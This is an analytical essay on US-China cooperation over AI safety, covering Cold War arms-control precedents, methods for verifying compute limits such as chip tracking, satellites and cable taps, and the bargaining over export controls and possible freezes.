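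In the early 1960s, the United States shared with Moscow basic designs for locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, as Bucknall and colleagues note, but few AI safeguards are so easy to separate from the system they protect.

Scientists already cooperate a good deal without asking their governments. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China passed Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner and still was in 2022, the last year with complete figures. But most AI safety papers by American researchers have no foreign coauthor.

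In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to update a list of priorities for safety research. They argued that rivals can share some of this work with little harm to their own interests, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for sales. Examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk and hardware that would let a state prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. They also called the misuse of open-weight models a shared problem, since released weights spread across borders.

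The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They were a wider group than the IDAIS signatories, but eight of the 14 people on the steering committee had signed at least one IDAIS statement, and a ninth had helped found the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. The argument that rivals have a mutual interest in such research also relies partly on Bucknall's paper, and Bucknall was a contributor. The three documents therefore corroborate each other less than they seem to.

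### The Pugwash precedent

Supporters of these meetings often compare them to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War starting in 1957. Many accounts credit Pugwash with helping to produce the 1963 test ban treaty and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the most detailed case for this in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). In 1962 the superpowers were arguing over how to detect underground nuclear tests. Washington wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, but Moscow thought they would be spies. That September, Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London suggested using sealed automatic earthquake detectors, later called "black boxes". In December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three of them, along with two or three inspections a year.

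This is much better evidence of influence than anything in the Lima case, because a specific technical idea moved from a scientists' meeting into a leader's letter within about three months. But the Americans wanted more inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. Although Pugwash shaped the negotiations, the two sides reached the 1963 treaty by leaving out underground tests, which the boxes were meant to detect.

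Pugwash's influence on the ABM Treaty was slower and harder to trace. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defenses would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get past them. Many Soviet officials found the idea absurd. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still telling President Johnson that defensive weapons were moral because they saved lives. Evangelista thinks repeated discussions gradually persuaded Soviet scientists, who then tried to persuade their leaders.

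Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) instead traces the theory behind the treaty to a group of American strategists around 1960, who first won over officials in Washington. Their ideas later reached Moscow by several routes, including Pugwash. On this account, the ideas shared at the meetings mattered because the US government had already adopted them.

Soviet leaders also had other reasons to change their minds. Their defenses around Moscow were expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack, and in 1969 the US Senate narrowly backed an American system that might have worked better. They could have wanted the treaty without accepting the scientists' theory. Historians also have more reason to study the Pugwash proposals that preceded treaties than the many that did not result in one. Pugwash probably did help with the ABM Treaty, by making the theory familiar before Soviet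 leaders needed it.

### Whom the participants speak for

Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend Pugwash meetings, and critics say the Chinese participants in today's talks aren't independent of their government either. Two signatories of the Shanghai statement work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. Others run state-backed laboratories or companies that need the government's goodwill. They could hardly sign a text that Beijing strongly opposed, and American readers can't tell whether a signature reflects a scientist's judgment or a ministry's.

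This makes their statements weaker evidence of what Chinese scientists believe, but it may make the talks more useful. Evangelista found that the Soviet scientists who mattered were those the leadership would listen to. A fully independent Chinese dissident might be more candid but have no influence. The American participants may have the opposite problem, since professors and safety researchers can say what they like but have few allies in the Trump administration.

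The objection that these meetings attract people who already agree is harder to answer. Six people signed all four IDAIS statements, and two of them worked for the groups that organized the series. A fifth statement from the same circle would reveal little about either government. The organizers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that Chinese officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, but it doesn't name the officials, and it is easy for officials to express enthusiasm to prominent visitors.

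Chan complains that AI safety experts too often assume China shares their worries. Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai contained his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. But it remained unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, meaning whether AI systems will pursue the goals their makers intend. A party journal had just used "human control" in a broader sense that included preserving people's own judgment and power.

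The Chinese delegation to the digital economy dialogue included officers of the national semiconductor association and an electronics trade group, who had come largely to discuss trade and chips. They still joined the Americans in asking for urgent talks on loss of control over AI. The request may have been part of a bargain, since the same document asks Washington to loosen its chip controls. But it is better evidence of a wider Chinese concern than another statement signed by Hinton and Bengio, because these delegates had less reason to agree.

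## Whether either side could check the other's promises

David Sacks, a top adviser to Trump on AI, thinks an AI agreement with China would be foolish because nobody could tell whether China was keeping it. Ronald Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" about his nuclear treaties with Moscow. But "in this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," Sacks said on Fox News in September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

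Sacks is right that there is little trust, but that alone isn't a reason to refuse a deal. Reagan's negotiators didn't trust Moscow either, and states design inspections for rivals they expect to cheat. In the low-risk version of the earlier game, trust didn't help, because a state got 81 points by racing against a rival that held back and only 50 if both held back. Suppose inspectors would catch a cheater with probability d, early enough for the other state to start racing too. If they did, each state would get 40, so cheating would be worth 81(1 − d) + 40d on average. That is less than 50 when d is above about 76%, so inspections that reliable can keep both states from cheating even when trust isn't enough.

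The objection depends on whether the United States and China are unable to verify each other's promises. Sacks contrasted China with the Soviet Union, but promises made during and since the Cold War have had very different results.

### Three promises and how they fared

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best case for inspections. It required the two superpowers to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. They also lived for years outside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what left the plant. The total ban made their job easier, because a single banned missile would prove a violation.

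Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. American intelligence agencies had found the missile without inspectors, but by American accounts the tests had begun by 2008, about six years before the accusation. The treaty held while the inspectors were there, although relations between the two countries were also better in those years.

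The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on turning anthrax, smallpox and plague into weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had little idea how large the program was until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

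Military and civilian work on AI can look alike, just as a laboratory that grows anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that makes a vaccine. But training a leading model takes a huge amount of specialized equipment that only a few companies make, and in that respect AI is more like missiles than biology.

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The accord had no inspectors, but victims and security companies could look for intruders themselves. FireEye, an American security company, reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) on 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. The number of networks these groups were actively inside fell from around 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

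The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord, so compliance can't be the whole explanation. FireEye also credited Xi's reorganization of the military, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American legal pressure, which included charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. The hackers may also have got better at hiding, since the count includes only detected break-ins.

There were also early signs of cheating. The security company CrowdStrike said hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to enter American technology and drug companies beginning the day after the announcement. In 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that the thefts were continuing, and a senior National Security Agency official said China was violating the accord. That year the Justice Department also charged two Chinese men over a hacking campaign it tied to China's Ministry of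 State Security. China denied the accusations. Outsiders could see enough to suspect a breach, but they needed about three years to build a public case, and the accord set no penalty.

### Counting the chips

An AI agreement would need inspections closer to those under the INF Treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that inspectors must monitor any place with enough computing power to break the rules. They would have to watch known chips, track new ones from the factory and find older ones that are hidden.

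New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of sites could record each chip and track it to its data center. Inspections would be harder politically, because Beijing would want its inspectors in factories in Taiwan, which it claims as its territory, and American inspectors would need to enter Chinese factories.

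For chips already in use, inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and leave cameras to make sure none go missing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start doing this immediately if they allowed the visits. A less intrusive method would have each chip report its location. Servers around the world would send it a signal and time the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be because signals can't travel faster than light. But someone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could fake its location, and Scher and Thiergart think today's chips probably need better protection against that.

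Neither method finds a chip that its owner doesn't declare. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include the country's many smuggled chips, and Beijing would want a promise that Washington wouldn't use the list to prosecute the suppliers. American authorities already search for smuggled chips in secret. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that in 2025 they were hiding location trackers in some suspicious shipments.

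A full count would also tell each government how much computing power the other has and where it is. Military planners could use the locations as a list of targets. In the race models described earlier, knowing more about a rival's strength sometimes makes a close race more dangerous.

### Satellites and electricity meters

Satellites can look for hidden data centers without anyone's permission. A data center's cooling equipment makes it recognizable. A site with about 10,000 H100 chips uses roughly 10 megawatts of electricity, and the rows of cooling towers needed to remove that much heat look odd beside such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program examining satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones.

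A data center with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter container. The threshold of 10,000 comes from one small public study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the study's data centers weren't hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

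Electricity records help inspectors spot data centers, which use a lot of power day and night, while most businesses use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. Inspectors would also need to get the records from the other country's power companies, and its government could falsify them. Even a correct record doesn't show whether the chips were training an AI model or forecasting the weather. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

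Both methods exist now and reveal few secrets. They are good for finding very large undeclared sites, but they show almost nothing about what happens inside them.

### Devices that record what chips do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to find out what AI chips are being used for. Security features built into a chip could log its work. Taps on the cables between chips could intercept the data they exchange. Sensors could measure the power the chips use, and inspectors could check whether the work the owner declared accounts for all of that power. Inspectors could also rerun part of the declared work on other computers to see if the results match.

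The hard part is checking a promise without giving away the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable that connects a data center to the outside world. The tap computes a hash of all the data that passes through, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. An inspector can later pick a hash and demand the original data. The data go to a secure facility, which checks them without revealing them. The owner can't substitute harmless data, because the hash wouldn't match.

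This design would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the building over the cables, but it wouldn't prevent the training run itself. Guards would still have to stop someone from carrying the model out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

A treaty would need much more than a demonstration. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones treaties need most are the least developed. A chip that reliably counts its own operations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about a secure processor that engineers could attach to existing chips. They think it could be ready to install in less than two years. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which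 the United States and China jointly control AI. The scenario assumes that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

These estimates differ largely because equipment for existing chips can be installed without waiting for companies to replace those chips. The shorter estimates also assume a serious effort. A government determined to cheat would try to defeat whatever the engineers built. For example, software can recognize AI training from power and network readings with 95% accuracy when the owner cooperates, but Ansari found no systematic test of its accuracy when the owner disguises the work.

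Scher and Thiergart also discuss a way to prevent violations without reading anything. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow very little data to pass between the groups. The chips could still answer customers' questions, because text contains little data, but they couldn't exchange enough data to train a large model together efficiently. This would require only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors to check that nobody adds a cable between groups.

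### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors could start work long before most of these devices are ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would use inspectors and tamper-proof cameras to monitor registered data centers continuously. If the inspectors still couldn't be sure what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and the inspectors would check that they stayed off. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with round-the-clock cameras.

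Inside an AI lab, inspectors could interview engineers and watch safety tests. They might catch a company that had skipped a test, but they would struggle to prove that the model they saw was the one the company used. Special chip features can run a model in a sealed environment that executes only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect such an environment from a well-equipped state.

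Laboratory inspections expose more secrets than any other method. An inspector who works for Chinese intelligence could learn how an American company trains its models simply by listening, and Beijing would have the same worry about American inspectors. In its summary of *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal system would prove that each side was following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. The paper examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, which is sensible because the methods have to work between rivals.

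Employees may notice violations that cameras miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but think their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 500 people knew about a secret training project, and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 39% within one year and 78% within three.

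Biopreparat shows the risk of relying on such numbers. It employed far more than 500 people and still kept its secret for about 15 years, because most employees knew only their own part and feared what would happen if they talked. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret project today could face a long prison sentence. An American engineer might also go to prison if the project was classified, but would have a better chance of reaching a journalist or a member of Congress. The United States would therefore probably find whistleblowers less useful than China would, unless an agreement protected them in both countries and gave them a safe way to reach the inspectors.

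Verification can combine several imperfect methods. Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent layers: the three kinds of device, whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary spying. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time, above the 76% needed in the game. But a government that controls the site, the staff and the power company might defeat several methods at once.

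### How much could a country hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate how many chips a country could hide, using Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Public information was enough to trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China without a named owner, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. On this estimate, the largest hidden data center could hold at most about a million chips, though nobody thinks all the unaccounted-for chips are in one place.

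Even a tenth of that would be enough to train a powerful model. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed does about 400 trillion operations a second, so 100,000 of them would do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is roughly five times Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). A site of that size would be difficult to hide, though the other side might still miss it.

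A cheater could also split the work among many small sites connected by ordinary internet lines. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modeled this for sites small enough to escape registration under the strictest published proposal. The hardware to pass that proposal's limit of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1.6 million. Passing 10²⁵, where European rules get stricter, would cost about $31 million, and passing the 10²⁶ in a California law would cost $3.8 billion.

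Costs rise so steeply because a scattered network wastes much of its computation. Rahman estimates that a model trained this way with 10²⁶ operations would be only about as good as one trained in an ordinary data center with a fifth as many. The cheater would also need thousands of sites, each with people who might talk. Rahman recommends registering groups of chips by their memory as well as their speed, and backing this up with chip tracking, financial investigations and whistleblowers.

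So a country could probably break a low limit in secret, but it is less clear that it could win the AI race that way. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of all chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to turn the other 1.5% into a decisive advantage. It reasons that AI progress takes a great deal of computing power, and everyone else would have vastly more. But the project's *Additional Research for Plan A* acknowledges that its researchers had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

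The estimate of a decade could be too long if somebody discovers a much more efficient way to train AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips can't rule out such a discovery in a secret data center. As better methods spread, a model that needs 100,000 chips today may need far fewer in a few years, so inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other kinds of monitoring do.

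In 1988 Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms negotiators, told the Senate to judge the INF Treaty by whether the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. By that standard, inspectors could miss some hidden chips without the agreement failing. When Sacks says "can't verify," he seems to be asking for certainty, which the INF Treaty did not provide.

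### Which promises are easiest to check

Some promises are much easier to check than others because each requires inspectors to see something different. The ratings below assume that both governments would let inspectors into their large data centers but not their military headquarters.

| Promise | What inspectors would need to see | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish the weights of dangerous models | The internet, and tests of what the model can do | Easy to notice, harder to agree on what is dangerous |
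| To cap very large training runs | Large data centers, and signs of hidden ones | Fairly easy at the largest sizes, harder as the cap gets lower |
| To test models before release | The tests, and proof that the company released the same model | Moderate |
| To limit how companies use AI internally | The daily work of their chips | Hard |
| To avoid certain kinds of AI research | Researchers' ideas and small experiments | Very hard |
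| To keep people involved in major military decisions | Weapons software and orders in combat | Very hard |
| To keep people in control of nuclear launches | Command systems that each state guards most closely | Very hard |

A cap on training is the easiest real limit on AI development to check, because a very large run occupies a big data center for weeks or months. Internal use is harder to check because companies can divide it up. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that many small sites running finished models might together use as much computing power as one giant site, without any being large enough to attract attention. Baker and colleagues caution that even if inspectors can prove a company obeyed a limit, such as a cap on the size of a training run, that doesn't prove the model is safe.

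A promise to keep a person in control of nuclear launches would be among the hardest to check. An American inspector who understood China's launch system well enough to confirm that a person was in control might also learn how to disable it, and technicians could change the software after the inspector left. But neither government gains much by breaking this promise, so it may hold without inspections.

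The promises the leaders made in Lima and Shenzhen are both among the hardest to check, which is probably part of why they made them. A promise that nobody can check is easy to make, for the reasons given earlier, while an agreement to cap training would require both governments to let outsiders into their data centers.

### Building the means of checking together

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States didn't ratify the treaty for 16 years, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In August and September 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests with their own instruments, first in Nevada and then in Kazakhstan. The governments wrote detailed measurement rules into a new protocol in 1990, and the treaty took effect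 that December.

Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent for AI. It produced a method both sides had seen work, and it introduced scientists from opposing weapons programs, who had spent their careers on them, to each other. But the Cold War was ending, and the governments might have settled the matter without the experiment.

Joint work on AI verification would reveal little about either government's intentions at first. A country that planned to cheat might be glad to take part, because it would learn where the verification devices were weak. It would have more reason to object once the other side's engineers wanted to install them in a data center it was using. The projects most likely to build trust are therefore the ones that begin to make cheating harder to hide.

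China wants the United States to go first. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked equally well on its own companies, the Associated Press reported. This demand is partly a debating point, but the United States could respond by testing monitoring devices in American data centers, where they would also be useful for domestic rules.

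Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programs and having outside experts try to defeat the equipment. The two governments could start with one ordinary commercial data center each. American engineers would try to run a secret job in theirs without Chinese devices detecting it, and Chinese engineers would try the same against American devices in China. If the devices failed, both governments would find out before relying on them.

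## Export controls and what each side would want from a deal

Even if inspectors could check a limit on AI, the two governments would still have to agree on where to set it. China has a reason to refuse a limit that freezes both countries' models where they are today, because that would preserve the American lead, and the United States has a reason to refuse one that lets Chinese companies catch up first. Dario Amodei has called for slowing AI while keeping the lead over China, which Washington could easily support but Beijing would find hard to accept.

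Smaller AI companies make a similar complaint about proposals for an industry-wide freeze. David Bellamy, who works at an AI institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, thinks the institute's model is about six months behind the best American ones, roughly level with those of the leading Chinese labs. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* quotes him as saying that in a freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share".

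### A freeze and a letter

Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser and later Joe Biden's domestic policy adviser, wants the United States and China to negotiate a "freeze-in-place". She described it in The Contrarian's interview *What Do Dictators and Rogue AI Have in Common?*. Each government would order its companies to stop training, developing and deploying their most sophisticated models. Experts from both countries and elsewhere would then work together to prevent misuse by hostile actors and loss of control. The freeze would last until they found a solution. Every later model would have to include that solution, and the competition could resume. Rice compares this to hockey leagues that stop their season for the Olympics, except that all the players would join one team.

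Rice thinks the freeze is fair because nobody would get ahead or fall behind while it lasted. That is roughly true of the models, but her description doesn't cover chips. American companies have about seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and they could keep building data centers during the freeze and restart with a bigger advantage. China might gain instead if Huawei used the time to improve its chips. The two governments would therefore have to settle the dispute over chips as part of the freeze to keep the balance from changing.

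China would lose little from a three-month freeze that kept it in second place, but nobody knows how long it would take to solve loss of control, and a freeze without an end date could keep China second for good. The two sides might also disagree about when the experts had finished, since Beijing would have more reason to call the problem solved early. Rice's best argument is that China's leaders, whose system rests on control, don't want to lose control of anything. If they thought the danger was as close as she does, they might well accept a few months' disadvantage.

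Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, made a broader proposal on September 23, the day before Xi's summit with Trump in Washington. They asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use frontier AI. They wanted the talks to cover oversight of models, human control over autonomous systems and "technological verification", according to extracts in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The Greek news site enikos.gr, citing Politico, reported that the agreement would slow, and possibly pause, development of the most advanced systems in both countries.

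The senators wanted Congress to keep working on rules at home in the meantime, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They noted that testing before release was voluntary in the United States, and said they didn't know how consistently China applied its own testing requirements.

Shared testing rules avoid most of the bargaining problem. If every new frontier model had to spend two months in testing, both countries would be delayed equally. The gap between them would stay about the same, and the one behind could still catch up. Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, compares such tests to crash tests for cars, but notes that AI models keep changing after release as developers update them and users discover new abilities. The rules would therefore need regular revision, which would give the two sides a reason to keep meeting.

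A pause is harder, and the senators' own record adds to the difficulty. Van Hollen and at least two other signatories, Elizabeth Warren and Ben Ray Luján, had also signed a letter from Wyden, Schumer and colleagues that urged Trump to stop using export controls "as a bargaining chip". They may be right that Trump had given up the controls for too little in return. But anyone who wants China to pause while ruling out the concession it wants most has to explain what else would persuade it.

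### What China asks for

China's main request is looser chip controls, which its officials have raised in AI talks since Geneva. They also want Washington to stop restricting Chinese AI companies. In October 2026, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke restrictions it called discriminatory and "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Bessent describes the dialogue as a place to discuss dangerous AI, while the ministry evidently also sees it as a place to settle trade complaints.

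It is less clear which chips would satisfy Beijing. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, and Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Yet The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) said that China didn't want them. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Washington granted licenses in May 2026, but that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter. One possible explanation is that Chinese companies want the chips but their government would rather they bought from Huawei.

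China would therefore probably care little about an offer of old chips. It would care more about Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which smugglers already bring in, and about chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act, still before Congress, would further restrict sales of those machines. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit calls such limits "a pretty big red line for China" in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

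AI Frontiers proposes a compromise in which the United States would sell China chips only as good as those China makes itself, keeping the American lead in computing power at a fixed size. Chinese companies would get a steady legal supply, but Beijing would be agreeing never to catch up in computing power, at least with American chips.

Chinese scholars such as Cai Cuihong also refuse to let Washington alone define the risks. They have a point, because how the main danger is defined determines which companies must change. Rules aimed at open-weight models would restrict mostly Chinese companies, while rules aimed at training the most powerful models would restrict mostly American ones.

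Cold War history adds to Chinese suspicion of such talks. According to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American in a Beijing meeting brought up the nuclear coordination that followed the Cuban missile crisis, and a Chinese participant replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China's rise.

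### An offer and a threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington has to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. If they are right about second place, Washington also has to offer China something. Throttling could target all of China's trade or only the chips and machines its AI companies need, and the two would work quite differently.

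Their starting point seems sound. For decades, China declined to join limits on nuclear weapons while its arsenal was far smaller than the American and Russian ones. It might accept second place in AI for a while, as it does now, but a treaty would oblige it to stay there.

Whether China also needs a threat depends on what each side expects from a race. Suppose AI is worth 100 points to the two countries together, but nothing if there is a catastrophe. A freeze avoids catastrophe and gives the United States 70 points and China 30. In a race without a catastrophe, the United States expects to keep its 70 points, while China expects to catch up and get 50. These forecasts are incompatible, but each country bargains based on its own.

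If both countries put the risk of catastrophe from a race at 20%, racing is worth 56 points to the United States and 40 to China. China would need at least 10 points on top of the freeze, perhaps in chips or a share of the profits, and the United States could offer as many as 14. At a 10% risk, racing is worth 63 points to the United States and 45 to China. China would then need at least 15 points and the United States would offer at most 7, so no offer would satisfy both.

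Now suppose Washington threatens to cut trade if China refuses. If trade were cut, China would lose 10 points and the United States 5. The table shows what happens in two cases, one where China is certain Washington would carry out the threat and one where both sides put the chance at 30%. The numbers are again only illustrative.

| Case | Racing, for the US | Racing, for China | Least China needs beyond a freeze | Most the US would give | Deal possible? |
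|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, no threat | 56 | 40 | 10 | 14 | Yes |
| 10% risk, no threat | 63 | 45 | 15 | 7 | No |
| 10% risk, certain throttling | 58 | 35 | 5 | 12 | Yes |
| 10% risk, 30% chance of throttling | 61.5 | 42 | 12 | 8.5 | No |

These numbers support combining an offer with a threat. Even if the throttling is certain, China needs 5 points more than a freeze would give it. But the threat works only if Washington is more than about 53% likely to carry it out.

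If a chip cutoff succeeded, the United States may also prefer to keep racing rather than make a deal. Suppose the cutoff slowed China's AI enough to move 10 points from China to the United States. China would settle for less, but racing would then be worth 73 points to the United States, more than it gets from a freeze. A trade cutoff makes bargaining easier because it hurts both sides.

Recent history suggests that a US threat to cut off trade may not be credible. Trump backed down from his 2025 trade war after "massive – and effective – Chinese retaliation", according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. In September 2025, Washington widened its export blacklist to cover firms owned by the companies on it. Beijing responded in October by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronics. Both governments then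 suspended these measures as part of a truce, according to CNA. A Chinese official might therefore put the chance that Washington would sustain a trade cutoff well below one-half.

Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, writes in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that the United States depends less on China than China depends on the world economy. But Washington can cut off only its own trade, so it would need many other countries to join in. McFaul opposes a complete break with the Chinese economy and says such a break would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade.

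China also has to believe that US pressure would stop if it agreed to a deal. If it expects Washington to restrict its AI development anyway, it has no reason to slow down first.

### New chip rules in the week of a summit

Events in November 2026 tested some of these ideas. Bessent had spent months pushing for tighter controls, with support from Secretary of State Marco Rubio, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a lighter approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Then Nvidia's chief executive resigned, and allegations emerged that a Singaporean company had diverted Nvidia chips to China. On November 16, hours before Bessent left for Asia with Trump, the Commerce Department announced a new rule. In an unusually frank statement, the department's export-control bureau said that the Treasury and the National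 Security Council had directed and written it (BIS, 2026).

The rule covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Supplying advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world now requires a license if the center gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the efficiency assumed earlier, 750 H100s running for 100 days could do only about 4% of the computation that went into GPT-5, so the rule affects even customers far too small to train a leading model. Linked data centers count together, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting up the work.

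Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and meets reporting rules. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license. However, the new rule removed an earlier control on exporting the weights of advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

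Beijing responded on Tuesday. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", Xinhua reported in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). Chinese officials use "long-arm jurisdiction" to mean applying American law to business between China and other countries. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

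Washington persisted, and the rule took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The presidents met in Shenzhen the same day. Xi said that the two sides should manage the differences they couldn't yet resolve and prevent escalation. CNA quotes James Chen, a diplomacy scholar in Taiwan, who thinks Beijing has prepared for the worst but would rather wait for Washington's next move.

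### Leverage or containment

Supporters of the controls can read the week as a success. Washington tightened its rules, and Xi still welcomed Trump and called for more coordination on AI risks. Without the controls, China might have less reason to talk, because it could hope to overtake the United States and negotiate once it was ahead. Washington's willingness to tighten chip rules during a summit also makes future threats to do so more believable.

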